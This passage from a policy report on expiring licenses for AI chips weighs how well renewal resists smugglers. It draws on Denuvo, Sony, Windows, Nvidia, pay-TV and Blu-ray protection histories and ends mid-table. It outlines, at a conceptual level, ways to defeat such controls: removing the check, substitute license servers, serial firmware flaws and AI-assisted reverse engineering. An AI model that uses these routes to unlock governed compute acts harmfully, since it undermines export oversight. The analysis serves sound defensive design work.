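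An attacker who must repeat an attack at every renewal may lose more from ruined chips than from the labor. If each weekly renewal permanently ruins 1% of the chips that are still working, about 59% remain after 52 renewals (0.99<sup>52</sup>), and the cluster has done about 78% of the work it would have done without losses. If each renewal ruins 5%, only 7% of the chips survive the year. Longer licenses reduce these losses considerably. With monthly renewals and 1% losses, 89% would survive. These figures assume that a failed attempt destroys the chip. If the attacker can try again, a failure only causes a delay.

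Large training runs would make repeated physical work even less practical. The chips in a cluster training one model must run together for weeks, so taking servers apart at every renewal would interrupt the whole run. An attack that requires delicate work each week could therefore be useless in a data center even if it works in a laboratory.

Making chips erase or destroy themselves when they detect tampering may add little to the cost of an attack, because the attacker can practice on a few dozen chips, learn what triggers the response, and avoid it on the rest. Losing 50 chips out of 10,000 adds to the fixed cost, F, but doesn't change the cost of opening the others.

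Rohlf pointed out that an adversary will take the shortest path to the computing power it needs. If chips without a license check are available for less than the cost of unlocking a governed one, the smuggler will buy those instead, and protection that raises the unlocking cost further is wasted. Petrie sets his target mainly with a secret billion-dollar project in mind, one outside any government that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. If the project spent its whole budget on unlocking 10,000 chips, it could spend $100,000 on each.

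### Changing the check between renewals

The formula assumes that a break, once found, still works at the next renewal. If the defender changes something before then, the attacker has to repeat part of the search, which is usually the part of an attack that takes the most work. Researchers have been trying to use such changes against software pirates for more than twenty years.

Jakobsson and Reiter (2002), in *Discouraging software piracy using software aging*, proposed making a program less useful over time unless the user installs updates. A patent on the technique, *Software aging method and apparatus for discouraging software piracy*, describes a program that uses a key for the current period to encrypt the files it creates. Every up-to-date copy can have the same key, and each update contains the key for the next period. If a word processor worked this way, a pirated copy from January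 would still run in February, but it could not open a document that a colleague wrote with the February version.

A pirate can keep up by obtaining each update and passing it on to customers. The scheme is meant to make this dangerous, because contacting customers every month leaves much more evidence than selling a program once, which raises the risk of being traced and prosecuted. Renewal might also raise the risk for chip smugglers who use false applications, because each new application gives the issuer another chance to detect the fraud.

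Aging works only against people who need to exchange files with up-to-date users. A smuggler's chips mostly exchange data with each other. If they all run the same outdated firmware, they can read each other's files for as long as the hardware lasts.

*biànliǎn*, by Collberg, Nagra and Snavely, describes a system that goes further by replacing the program itself while it runs. A server keeps sending the user's computer new pieces of the program, each in a disguised form. Some pieces contain deliberate errors that later pieces correct, and others would crash the program if anyone ran them. The computer never holds a complete and correct program, so an attacker needs more than a copy of its memory from any one moment.

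To stop users from ignoring the new pieces, the server also keeps changing the form of the requests it will accept. An online game, for example, has to ask the server what is in each room the player enters. If the server has just renamed that request, a player who refused the latest update can't keep playing. For this to work, Collberg and colleagues say, the server must provide a service that the user's program can't make progress without. Their prototype was still under construction and they disguised the code by hand, so the paper shows how such a system might work but not how well it resists attack.

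Abrath, Coppens and colleagues (2020), in *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection*, built a more complete system and applied it to two industrial products. One was a library for playing encrypted films from Nagravision, a pay-television security company, with about 306,000 lines of source code. The other was a program for managing software licenses. Both kept working, with delays that users barely noticed.

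The slowdown depended on which code the server replaced. In tests on a file-compression program, replacing all the functions every second made the program 132% slower, while replacing only functions that accounted for about 20% of the running time, also every second, made it 16% slower. These tests were deliberately demanding. Replacing code that runs once a week, as a license check might, would slow a program very little.

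The evidence that replacement stops attackers is much weaker. Professional attackers spent several months on the two industrial products, but they tested only versions without code replacement, because the project had scheduled their work while replacement was still being developed. The researchers later did their own check and concluded that replacement would have blocked the steps the attackers used, but confidentiality agreements kept them from giving details. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a failed professional attack on the finished system would be.

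A new version also has to differ enough from the last one that attackers can't easily reuse what they learned. Coppens and colleagues describe someone using a comparison tool to transfer what people had learned about an old version of World of Warcraft to a new one. Small changes therefore add little work for the attacker. When they had a program randomly vary the code in each version, comparison tools could rule out only about 90% of it, leaving about a hundred times as much to inspect. The varied programs ran 20 to 39% slower at the milder setting. The stronger setting slowed them further without adding much protection.

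In the formula for the attacker's work, a change at every renewal adds n × G, where G is the work of finding the break again. If G were as large as the original 2,000 hours, 52 changes would take the attacker 104,000 hours. That total does not grow with the number of chips, so it comes to 1,040 hours per chip for a smuggler with 100 chips and about 10 hours per chip for one with 10,000. To meet Rohlf's standard, the issuer would also have to send different code to each chip. Abrath and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, using 600 versions of each piece of code and a server that picked among them at random.

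Varying the code hides a flaw without removing it, though. An attacker who understands the flaw only has to find where it has moved, and software may be able to do that. Rohlf expected that a state could extract and study the firmware, and he thought no amount of disguise could guarantee its security.

AI is making this kind of study faster. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine AI models understood two small programs without their source code, and compared the results with those of 48 people who had done the same tasks. Three models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) scored about as well as the ten best people on each task. They took about 11 minutes, while those people averaged 75 minutes on one task and 47 on the other. Anyone can download and run Kimi K3, so an attacker could use it without an American company's permission.

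If the same speedup of about seven times applied to finding a break again, the 104,000 hours would fall to about 14,000. That is a big assumption, because the test programs were compact, and Doria and colleagues found that many real ones would not fit in a model's working memory all at once. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (April 2026) reported that unfamiliar disguises still disrupted AI agents, which were likely to fail on disguised programs. The models are improving fast, so a chip designer shouldn't count on this weakness lasting.

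Defenders can use AI too. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites programs to make their flaws harder for AI models to find. Developing the rewriting rules took about 433 hours and $731. After that, the median program took 12 minutes and $1.31 to rewrite. At that price, a different version for each of 10,000 chips would cost about $13,000 per renewal, although chip firmware is very different from web programs.

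The risk of releasing a flawed version may matter more than the cost of producing new ones. Weekly changes would mean 52 releases a year, with a week to test each. A smuggler would need only one bad release to get around the license, provided the expired chips can still install it. The issuer could reduce this risk by rearranging the code without changing what it does, but such changes do the least to remove flaws.

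New firmware can stop an attack only if the chip receives it. A smuggler who tampers with the meter needs a genuine license after each power cut, and the issuer can then require new firmware that may detect the tampering. If the smuggler has removed the license check, the chip no longer needs a license and will run the same code for years. The smuggler then needs to find a working attack only once, however often the issuer changes the firmware on other chips.

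A game company can make players accept new code because part of the game runs on the company's server. An AI chip in a customer's building does all its own computing, so the seller could get the same leverage only by keeping the chips and renting out time on them.

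## Games and business software that must keep checking in

Some programs run entirely on the customer's machine but stop working unless the seller keeps renewing their permission, so they resemble an expiring chip license more closely than most DRM does. The newest example dates from April 2026, when pirates announced that they could bypass Denuvo, a widely used copy protection for PC games, in every single-player game that had it. The publisher 2K then reportedly gave at least three of its games permissions that last only 14 days.

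As of December, it is still unclear whether anyone has cracked those 14-day permissions. The press has not reported cracks of the three games since, but nobody seems to have published a test of the new check, and in August 2K released its next basketball game without Denuvo. Even so, the episode helps distinguish faking a renewal, which is hard, from removing the need for one, which is much easier on a PC.

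### How Denuvo worked before April

Denuvo GmbH, an Austrian subsidiary of the security firm Irdeto, sells software that publishers build into their games. The first time a buyer starts a protected game, Denuvo's server issues an activation token for that PC, and the game stores it. Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* explains that a change to the PC can force a new activation, and that too many changes can lock the player out for 24 hours. Some Linux players of Capcom's *Pragmata* hit a five-machine limit because each new version of their compatibility software counted as another machine. But a player who changed nothing could often stay offline for months or longer, because the token depended on the machine, not the date.

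Denuvo has held up better than most game protection, largely because the company kept changing it. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, crackers needed about a month to defeat the first version in 2014. An upgrade then held them off for about a year and a half, until they were again cracking games on release day in 2017. Denuvo added another layer of disguise around 2018, and the crackers had caught up by 2019. From 2020 to 2025, apparently only two people were trying to crack it, and most protected games stayed uncracked. This record gives some support to the idea that new code makes attackers repeat their search, though the small number of attackers must have helped too.

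Copy protection that lasts three months gives a game publisher most of what it needs, but a chip license that lasted only three months would have failed. Tom's Hardware cites a 2024 University of North Carolina study, which found that a cracked game earns about 20% less in its first 12 weeks and that a crack after that makes almost no difference to revenue. Some publishers remove Denuvo themselves after about three months.

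In December 2025 the group MKDev published and documented a new way to bypass Denuvo, and others soon adapted it to more games. The method uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system. Denuvo runs on top of Windows like any other program, so its checks of the PC pass through the hypervisor, which can return the results needed to pass them.

Pirates call this a bypass because it leaves the game mostly unchanged and tricks the protection from outside. A crack changes the game's own code so that the protection no longer stops it, and usually takes longer to make. DSOGaming reported that the bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared within about an hour of the game's release in February 2026, while the crack took about six weeks. Many people preferred to wait for the crack because a bypass requires users to turn off some of Windows' security features and give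 a stranger's software control of the whole computer.

A Reddit list of games that nobody had cracked or bypassed reached zero on April 27, according to Kotaku's *Hackers Have Bypassed Denuvo DRM In Every Game*. The list left out games that need a server to play, and PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* notes that the claim excludes virtual reality games.

### Why a bypass cannot issue a new token

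Reports of 14-day tokens in *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns* appeared the same week. When a token runs out, the game will not load until the player goes online to get a new one, which lasts another 14 days, according to Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM*.

The reports originated with a Discord post by Andreh, who helped develop the bypass. Kotaku asked 2K and Denuvo about it but had received no reply by publication. Andreh opposes the product he was describing, but he had little reason to invent an obstacle to his own software. Irdeto had also told the news site TorrentFreak in March that it was working on updated security for the affected games.

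If Denuvo checks which processor a PC contains, the correct answer stays the same, so a bypass can reuse it indefinitely. A renewed token, however, has to come from Denuvo's server. Denuvo does not publish how its tokens work, but a server normally signs such a message with a key that never leaves the server, so even a bypass that controlled everything on the PC would be unable to forge the signature.

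Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* called the new check impossible for the bypass to emulate. Notebookcheck predicted the check would have no effect on pirates, since the bypass already tricks Denuvo into approving a PC. Tom's Hardware has the better argument, because approving a PC that already has a token is different from issuing the next token.

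"Impossible" may still be too strong, because a bypass would not need a new token if it could make an old one look current. The game must detect that 14 days have passed, but a PC's owner controls its clock. Chip licenses that expire on a fixed date have the same problem. Denuvo may have other ways to tell the time, but neither it nor 2K has described them.

Removing the check would work whatever the token contains, because the code that reads the token and decides whether to start the game is in the game file on the pirate's disk. Once a cracker changes that code, the game starts even with an expired token and no longer needs the server. Unlike a console, a PC will run the altered file.

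The anonymous cracker voices38 has specialized in this kind of work. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* describes these cracks as patching Denuvo's checks directly. DSOGaming points out that most of the protection keeps running in the background afterward. The cracker only has to change the parts that can stop the game, so changing a few checks may defeat a protection with thousands of layers of obfuscation.

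A crack is much more useful if it keeps working after the license deadline. PlayGround.ru's *Статистика*, an August 2026 item on a Russian games site, reports that voices38 took an average of nine to ten days to crack each game. A 14-day token needs 26 renewals a year. If each renewal required a new crack, keeping one game open for a year would take about 250 days of work. Because these cracks are permanent, the same 250 days is enough to open 26 games, and each crack works for everyone who downloads it.

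The tokens also arrived late. If pirates had already bypassed the three games by April, as they said, the versions they were sharing had no 14-day limit, and anyone who kept a copy could ignore the update. Owners of AI chips sold without a license check could likewise ignore an update that added one.

### What happened to the games with tokens

On September 14, 2026, Denuvo sued voices38 in a US court. The complaint lists 26 games, including 2K's *Mafia: The Old Country*, but none of the three games with reported tokens. Those three were also not among the six games cracked in about 24 hours that month, according to Notebookcheck's *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours*.

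This is only weak evidence that the tokens worked. The complaint covers only one cracker and was already out of date when Denuvo filed it. A cracker also had little reason to work on these three games. Two are annual sports games, which lose value when the next edition comes out. People who wanted to play any of the three for free could presumably use the versions from before the update.

There is one hint to the contrary. In August the bypass group DenuvOwO released an update for another 2K game, *WWE 2K26*, according to PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO обновили гипервизор-взломы для Crimson Desert Enhanced, Street Fighter 6*. If that game used a 14-day token, someone had found a way past it, but no public report establishes that the game used one.

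2K then released *NBA 2K27* without Denuvo, the first game in the series to come out without it in several years, according to PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto теряет клиентов*. 2K's parent company, Take-Two, also removed Denuvo from *PGA TOUR 2K25* in the fall, according to PlayGround.ru's *Take-Two удалила защиту Denuvo из PGA TOUR 2K25*. If the tokens had clearly protected sales of *NBA 2K26*, 2K would probably have used them again on its successor.

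There are other possible explanations. Some reports describe Denuvo's contracts as charging monthly or for each activation. Players also dislike the software, and a sports game can rely on online modes that pirates cannot use. Other publishers were dropping Denuvo too. TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026) reports that IO Interactive removed it two months after the game's launch. 2K may have decided that copy protection wasn't worth paying for, with or without renewal.

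Most likely, the tokens stopped the bypass on updated copies, at least at first, and nobody with the skill to remove the check took much interest in these games. If so, the tokens succeeded against a bypass that had just reached every other game, but that does not show that a 14-day limit can withstand a cracker who wants to remove it.

The lawsuit may have reduced the supply of bypasses more than the tokens did. DenuvOwO, whose bypasses had covered more than 60 games, reportedly disbanded in late September because of the lawsuit. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, reports one forum user's suspicion that every release contains the bypass's source code, in which case someone else could take over fairly easily.

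Denuvo has had less success pursuing voices38 personally. It obtained subpoenas for Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs the game store Steam. Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that they had produced no name or address by late November. Discord had only a deleted account, Reddit objected to the request, and Valve's records for seven accounts contained different billing names and pointed to several countries. Denuvo asked the court for 90 more days. Meanwhile, voices38 released cracks for *Atomfall* in October and *Phantom Blade Zero* in November.

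Lawsuits seem to have had the clearest effect of any part of Denuvo's campaign, but they would probably help a chip regulator least. They can frighten people who publish their work and live in a country with functioning courts. A company that unlocks smuggled chips does not need to publish anything, and a foreign court cannot do much to it if its own government wants the chips.

### Sony's 30-day timer

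In the same week as the Denuvo reports, PlayStation owners noticed a 30-day timer on newly purchased digital games. Many concluded that they would have to connect their consoles every month or lose access. Such a requirement would have been a very good test of recurring renewal on some of the world's most popular consoles.

Sony then explained that each purchase needs only one online check. Video Games Chronicle's *PlayStation finally explains 30-day timer for digital games* quotes a spokesperson as saying that "no further check-ins are needed" afterward. The console first receives a temporary license, and the check replaces it with a permanent one. TechRadar's *Sony clarifies ongoing PlayStation DRM issue* adds that the timer applies to games bought after a system update in March and reportedly doesn't affect earlier purchases.

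Sony did not give a reason, but the most popular theory concerns refunds. Customers can return a digital game within 14 days if they have not installed it. A forum user called Andshrew suggested that pirates were buying games, copying the permanent licenses off hacked PlayStation 4 consoles, and then claiming refunds. Players who watched their timers reported that the license seemed to become permanent after 14 days, when the refund period ended.

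If that is right, someone who buys a game on May 1 gets a license that runs until May 31. From May 15 they can no longer get a refund, so Sony can safely give the console a permanent license when it next connects. If a pirate copies the license on May 2 and takes the refund, the copy will stop working at the end of the month. TechRadar describes a simpler fraud, in which the buyer takes the refund and keeps the console offline to keep playing. The timer would limit that to 30 days as well.

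The refund theory would explain why the deadline applies only once, because the fraud it describes is possible only in the first two weeks. An AI chip, however, can change hands at any time. If chips came with 30-day licenses that one successful check made permanent, a smuggler could install them somewhere legal, wait for the check, and ship them elsewhere in the second month. The check would have some value because it would catch shipments that never reach the buyer, but the issuer would have no control over the chips after that.

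A "30-day license" can mean a license that someone renews every 30 days for as long as the device is in use, or a trial period that ends in permanent permission, as with Sony's one-time check. A law requiring licenses on AI chips would need to specify which kind.

### Windows computers and shared graphics processors

Businesses have used renewable permissions for much longer than game players have, and mostly accept them. Microsoft offers large customers a form of Windows activation that lasts 180 days. The customer runs an activation server on its own network and registers it with Microsoft once. After that, the customer's computers activate through the local server and don't need to contact Microsoft.

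According to Microsoft's documentation for administrators, each computer tries to renew its activation every seven days, and each success restores the full 180 days. In normal use a computer therefore has at least 173 days left, so an outage of several months would do no harm. The server activates ordinary Windows computers only after at least 25 have contacted it, so a genuine server is of little use to someone with two or three PCs.

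If a computer goes 180 days without reaching the server, Windows keeps working but shows activation reminders and blocks some cosmetic settings. Microsoft can be lenient because its large customers have signed contracts and do not want to be caught using unlicensed software, whereas a smuggler would put up with the reminders.

Nvidia already uses shorter licenses for its data center processors, but only for one type of use. Its virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines (simulated computers running on one physical server) share a graphics processor. Each virtual machine borrows a license from a license server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. By default, the lease lasts one day, and the machine renews it in the background well before it expires.

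According to Nvidia's licensing guide, a virtual machine without a license runs at full capability for its first 20 minutes. The software then limits it to 15 frames a second, and to 3 after 24 hours. Those limits are 25% and 5% of a normal 60 frames a second, compared with the 1% of full speed that RAND proposed for governed accelerators. The machine returns to full speed when it gets a license.

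Nvidia's short lease is mainly a way to track how many licenses are in use. A company might buy 100 licenses for 300 employees because only 100 of them work at the same time. If a virtual machine crashes without returning its license, the company gets the license back when the lease ends. The lease must be short for this to work, but it does not have to withstand attempts by the company itself to bypass it.

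Lease lengths that suit office software could be far too long for AI chips. The next table applies each period above to a cluster of 10,000 chips that loses its permission just after a renewal and has nothing in reserve. Each chip again performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

| Length of permission | Where it is used | Most work by 10,000 chips before they stop | Training runs at the EU threshold |
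|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Nvidia virtual GPUs, by default | 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations | 0.03 |
| 14 days | 2K's reported Denuvo tokens | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 0.5 |
| 30 days | Sony's temporary license | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 1 |
| 180 days | Windows volume activation | 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 6 |

A cluster that lost permission could finish six large training runs within Microsoft's period, but would barely begin one within Nvidia's one-day lease. Nvidia's example also shows that daily renewal is practical in a data center, as long as the license server is close by and the process is automatic.

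### When the machine trusts another server

Both companies let customers run the license server in their own building, because many businesses keep some of their computers off the internet. The software therefore has to accept renewals from a server the customer set up. Substitute license servers have appeared for both systems, and they exploit the owner's ability to make the software trust another server.

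A computer that accepts a substitute server still requests and receives renewals on schedule, and would stop working or display a warning without them. But the company that set the deadline no longer decides who gets renewed. Each renewal takes the owner almost no work, so the break is effectively permanent even though nobody has removed the checks.

Shorter leases do not help against a substitute server, which can renew a machine every minute as easily as every 180 days. Requiring the latest software at each renewal does not help either, since the substitute can leave out that condition. The seller may release new software that rejects the substitute, but the owner has no deadline to install it.

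Denuvo's tokens are harder to imitate because customers never run the server. Denuvo issues every token, so the game doesn't need to accept any others. To use a substitute token, a pirate would first have to change the game to accept it, and anyone able to do that could delete the check instead.

A PC's owner can edit whatever the software uses to recognize the right server, but could not edit a verification key fixed in a chip's silicon. The chip would accept a license from any server as long as the issuer had signed it, so redirecting its requests would only cut off its renewals. To make chips accept forged licenses, an attacker would have to alter the circuit on every chip or get hold of the real signing key.

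Petrie's firmware design falls between these two. The manufacturer's signature on the firmware stops the owner from replacing the issuer's key, but only as long as secure boot has no flaw.

A fixed key creates a problem for isolated data centers, whose owners may want their own license server for the same reasons Microsoft's customers do. The simplest solution is to let the local server store and deliver a reserve of licenses but not sign new ones. A smuggler who stole the server along with the chips would then gain only the licenses already on it.

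The issuer could also let the local server sign a limited number of licenses. For example, it might give the server a certificate that covers licenses 41 to 44 for each chip in the building. The chip would check the issuer's signature on the certificate and the server's signature on the license, and it would refuse license 45 until the issuer signed a new certificate. Microsoft's activation servers, by contrast, register once and can then renew computers indefinitely. With weekly licenses, the limited server could keep the chips running for four weeks without the issuer, the same as holding four licenses in reserve.

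## Pay television and Blu-ray: keys and code replaced on a schedule

The 14-day tokens in 2K's games had only a few months of testing, and few crackers seem to have cared about them. Pay-television companies and film studios kept replacing their keys and code for years, against pirates who made a living by breaking the protection. The companies' record gives a better idea of how long each change delays pirates.

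### Keys, subscriptions and cards

Pay-television operators in the 1990s could change some parts of their systems more often than others. The key that unscrambled the picture changed about every half second. Operators updated a subscriber's rights, meaning the channels the household had paid for, by sending a message to the smartcard. They replaced the card itself at most about once a year, and the set-top box far less often. *Copyright and DRM* explains that designers put the secrets in the card because, if someone broke the security, replacing cards cost much less than replacing boxes.

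For a program the household had paid for, the card computed the picture key as follows:

picture key = MAC(K; M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub>, M<sub>3</sub>, M<sub>4</sub>)

M<sub>1</sub> to M<sub>4</sub> are control messages sent with the picture, K is a master key inside the card, and MAC is a function that nobody can compute without K. New messages produced a new picture key twice a second, so a stolen one worked for at most half a second. But K lasted much longer, and anyone who extracted it could compute each new picture key just as a subscriber's card did.

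To recover, the operator had to get a new master key K to every legitimate card while keeping it from the pirates' copies. *Copyright and DRM* describes how one system, Eurocrypt, did this with group keys. Suppose there are eight cards and pirates have copied card 2. Cards 5 to 8 share one group key, cards 3 and 4 share another, and card 1 has its own key. The operator sends the new K three times, encrypted once under each of these keys. Card 2 and its copies have none of the three keys, so they cannot read the messages.

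Doubling the number of cards adds very few messages. Even with ten million subscribers, a complete key change took fewer than fifty messages, including those that replaced the group keys card 2 knew. At ten messages a second, sending them takes about five seconds. The operator still had to find out which card the pirates had copied, and a pirate card could contain keys from several subscribers.

### The card wars

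In the mid-1990s, pirates copied each new card within months. Operators could not afford to keep replacing their cards, because new ones cost several dollars per subscriber and most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month. By the middle of 1995, Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards, most of them sold by mail order from Dublin. The pirates' costs were low. One of them, Chris Cary, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to work out the design of Sky's card.

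Operators therefore looked for ways to block pirate cards without replacing the genuine ones. They bought pirate cards and studied how these differed from their own. One of their better tricks was to send a control message that the card ran as a program. If the program relied on a quirk that the pirates had not reproduced, the pirate cards computed the wrong key and their owners lost the picture. Anderson advises operators to let a pirate gain many customers before disabling the cards, because the failure then destroys the pirate's reputation. If operators wait too long, however, the pirate may have enough money to become a lasting problem.

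The American satellite broadcaster DirecTV fought an especially long battle over its "H" cards, which came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. According to The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001), the company first broadcast a program that searched the cards for pirate code and damaged the software on any card that had it. Pirates responded by making their cards read-only. DirecTV then added a few bytes of data to every H card and reprogrammed the receivers to reject cards without them, so pirates had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again.

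DirecTV had made 63 of these updates by November 2000. By then the pirates had realized that the bytes were pieces of a program, and that the finished program could disable their cards. DirecTV gave the command to run it on January 21, 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. The program wrote an endless loop into a part of each card's memory that could be written only once, so nobody could erase it.

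DirecTV never published a count of the cards it disabled. In Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*, a spokesman called the strike "by far our most successful effort", and a pirate website estimated that it hit 75 to 80% of hacked cards. The Register reported thousands of cards. Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back* reports more than 200,000 users, most of them in Canada, but names no source for the number and misdates the strike by six days. DirecTV very likely disabled most of the altered H cards. The total was at least in the thousands and may have been much higher.

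Some pirates were unaffected because they had already replaced the card with a PC that imitated it. Others soon bought something similar. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reported that dozens of websites were selling workarounds that used a PC to keep the damaged card away from the satellite signal, so DirecTV's commands could no longer reach it. The operator of one pirate site expected this to work until DirecTV stopped serving H cards.

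An earlier strike had also given DirecTV only temporary relief. In July 1999 the company shut down most known pirate cards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but eighteen months later there were enough pirate cards to justify another attack. The strikes made piracy more expensive. A publisher quoted by the Los Angeles Business Journal thought that pirates' customers who kept paying for repairs could have bought legitimate service for the same money.

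DirecTV ended the fight over H cards by replacing them. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reports that in the next swap, in 2002, the company planned to mail more than 15 million new cards in six months for "several tens of millions of dollars", hundreds of times what Cary paid to have Sky's card analyzed. The swap also seems to have taken much longer than planned. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that DirecTV issued H cards until October 2002 and their successors until April 2004. If H cards went out of service in October 2002, the pirates' workaround could have lasted up to 21 months.

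In February 2003, DirecTV's newest card was less than a year old. The company saw no sign that anyone had broken it, Next TV's *Feds Indict 17 as Satellite Card Hackers* reported. But DirecTV was already having trouble keeping the design secret. The month before, the FBI had arrested a man on charges of stealing information about the card that ended up on hacker websites, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Los Angeles Man Arrested for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2003).

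Raids on the pirates' repair business before the 2003 indictments produced two 24-foot truckloads of customer records and other data. DirecTV was demanding money from people who had bought pirate cards, but it went too far and sued people merely for possessing smartcard devices. In 2004, after talks with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, it promised to stop those suits, according to EFF's *DirecTV to Narrow Anti-Piracy Campaign* (2004).

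### Sharing one genuine card

DirecTV's strikes worked because pirates had altered their cards. A pirate could avoid them by using a genuine card, since every card gives the same picture key for the same program. Hobbyists first did this with recordings. One subscriber logged the keys and posted them online, and others videotaped the scrambled program and unscrambled it later. Like the blockers, this method needed extra equipment, so it never became common.

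Faster internet connections made the videotape unnecessary. In card sharing, a pirate connects a paid-for card to a server, which sends each new key to customers while the program airs. The card is unaltered, so searching it for pirate code finds nothing. Eurocrypt's keys were only 60 bits long, so at two keys a second, each viewer would need 120 bits a second. A server could supply 10,000 viewers with 1.2 megabits a second, plus some overhead.

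A key that changes every half second changes about 63 million times a year, far more often than anyone proposes to renew a chip license. Automation hid these changes from the pirate's customers, but the changes still kept the customers dependent on the pirate's server. Someone who sold altered cards could take the money and disappear, whereas a card-sharing business needs a server that stays online, a subscription and regular payments, all of which investigators can trace. If they find the server, or the pay-TV operator cancels the card behind it, every customer loses the picture at once. The keys don't help identify the card, because every genuine card produces the same ones.

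A smuggler could not share a chip license this way, because each license works on only one chip. But the holder of a licensed chip could rent its computing power over the internet to someone barred from buying the chip. The chip would stay in an approved data center, and its license would renew normally. The issuer could end the arrangement by refusing the next license, but only if it discovered the customer.

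### Shutting out a leaked Blu-ray key

The studios put new keys on the high-definition discs themselves because there was no broadcast signal to carry them. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protected both Blu-ray and its rival, HD DVD. AACS used three layers of keys, according to Freedom to Tinker, a blog by Princeton computer scientists. A title key decrypts one film. The disc contains several encrypted copies of the title key, each decrypted with a different processing key. A player computes the processing key it needs from its own device keys.

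In early 2007, every disc seemed to use the same list of 512 processing keys, and each player could compute exactly one of them. To block a compromised player, the studios could press new discs with a list that excluded its keys. The player would still play old discs, since nobody could change the lists already on them.

Keeping a Blu-ray player with excluded keys offline would not help its owner play new films. Schneier on Security's *AACS Cracked?* points out that the exclusion takes effect through the disc, so the player doesn't have to receive or obey any command. A console could keep its flaw by staying offline, but the Blu-ray player lacks what it needs to decrypt new discs.

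In February 2007 a hobbyist called Arnezami published a processing key, taken from a software player, that opened every disc on the market. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS* calls this surprising, because the studios could have used different lists on different discs. A single key would then have opened far fewer discs, and the leak would have been easier to trace. The published key narrowed the source only to 1/512 of all possible players.

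AACS LA, the group that runs AACS, responded in April by announcing that it would expire the keys of the affected software players. It told customers to download updates with new keys. New keys alone would not have been enough, because attackers could have extracted them with the same method. Freedom to Tinker's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explained that the players' makers also had to restructure the programs, which was probably why the response had taken months. It guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract the new keys.

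The first discs that excluded the leaked keys were due on May 22. On May 17, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold disc-copying software, released a version that could copy them. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reported that SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the studios had excluded all the others. Someone had published the new processing key by the end of the month, according to HITB's *Latest AACS Processing Key released* (2007).

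The studios could exclude SlySoft's key too, but the AACS license promised player manufacturers 90 days' notice to update their products. Even without that rule, pressing and shipping new discs would have taken several weeks. An attacker with four secret keys could release them one at a time and stay ahead of the studios for nearly a year. Someone attacking AI chips could do the same with firmware flaws, using one until the manufacturer repairs it and then moving to the next. Frequent renewals would help the issuer only if the manufacturer can find and repair each flaw quickly.

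### Security code on every disc

AACS could replace keys, but the method of protection stayed the same. Paul Kocher and his colleagues at the security company Cryptography Research wanted to make the method replaceable too. *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (Kocher, Jaffe et al., 2003) argued that someone would eventually break any protection used in a popular format, so designers should plan for recovery. It compared piracy to credit card fraud. Magnetic stripes were easy to copy, yet card companies had kept fraud below 0.1% of transactions by watching for it and responding.

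In their design, every player contains a simple virtual machine, a program that runs other programs in a standard way. Each disc carries its own security code, which the player runs during playback. The code can check the player's model, its software version and what is connected to it. Depending on the results, the code can play the film or block it, and may lower the quality on a player with weak security. If pirates get around the code on one disc, the studio can put different code on the next without replacing anyone's player.

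The design also gave more control to the studios, which lost money from piracy and so had a good reason to write good security code for their own films. Player manufacturers paid for security but got little benefit from it. By the same reasoning, a license issuer should probably write or test the license check rather than leave it entirely to the chip maker.

Recovery depends on knowing what the pirates broke. Kocher and colleagues therefore proposed that a disc carry two slightly different versions of parts of perhaps 500 video frames. The security code would choose between the versions based on which player was running it, so the pattern in a pirated copy would reveal which equipment had made it. A shared pay-television key does not reveal which equipment it came from.

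Kocher and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that new code protects only new titles and that no code can stop someone from recording the picture off a screen. They also expected that the police would still have to deal with the most determined pirates. They had a commercial interest in the approach, since their company held patents on it and later sold the resulting product, BD+, to Macrovision for $45 million, according to BetaNews' *SlySoft's AnyDVD cracks BD+...again* (2008).

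BD+ was ready in the summer of 2007, and in July a member of its standards board predicted that nobody was likely to break it for ten years, according to Slashdot's *Blu-ray BD+ Cracked*. Twentieth Century Fox began using it in October, according to HITB's *BD+ Copy Protection Cracked* (2008). By November, SlySoft was advertising a way to copy the discs. BetaNews did not consider this a real break, although the copies would play under certain conditions.

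On March 19, 2008, SlySoft released software that removed BD+ protection. *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes* (Bender, 2008) reported that it worked on most titles but not on the newest, *Hitman*. A slightly changed version of BD+ was broken soon afterward. Macrovision introduced a third version around the end of November, and SlySoft broke it in about a month, according to TechSpot. SlySoft had expected to need until February.

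| Change | On sale | Broken | Time it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACS discs that excluded the leaked keys | May 22, 2007 | May 17, 2007 | None |
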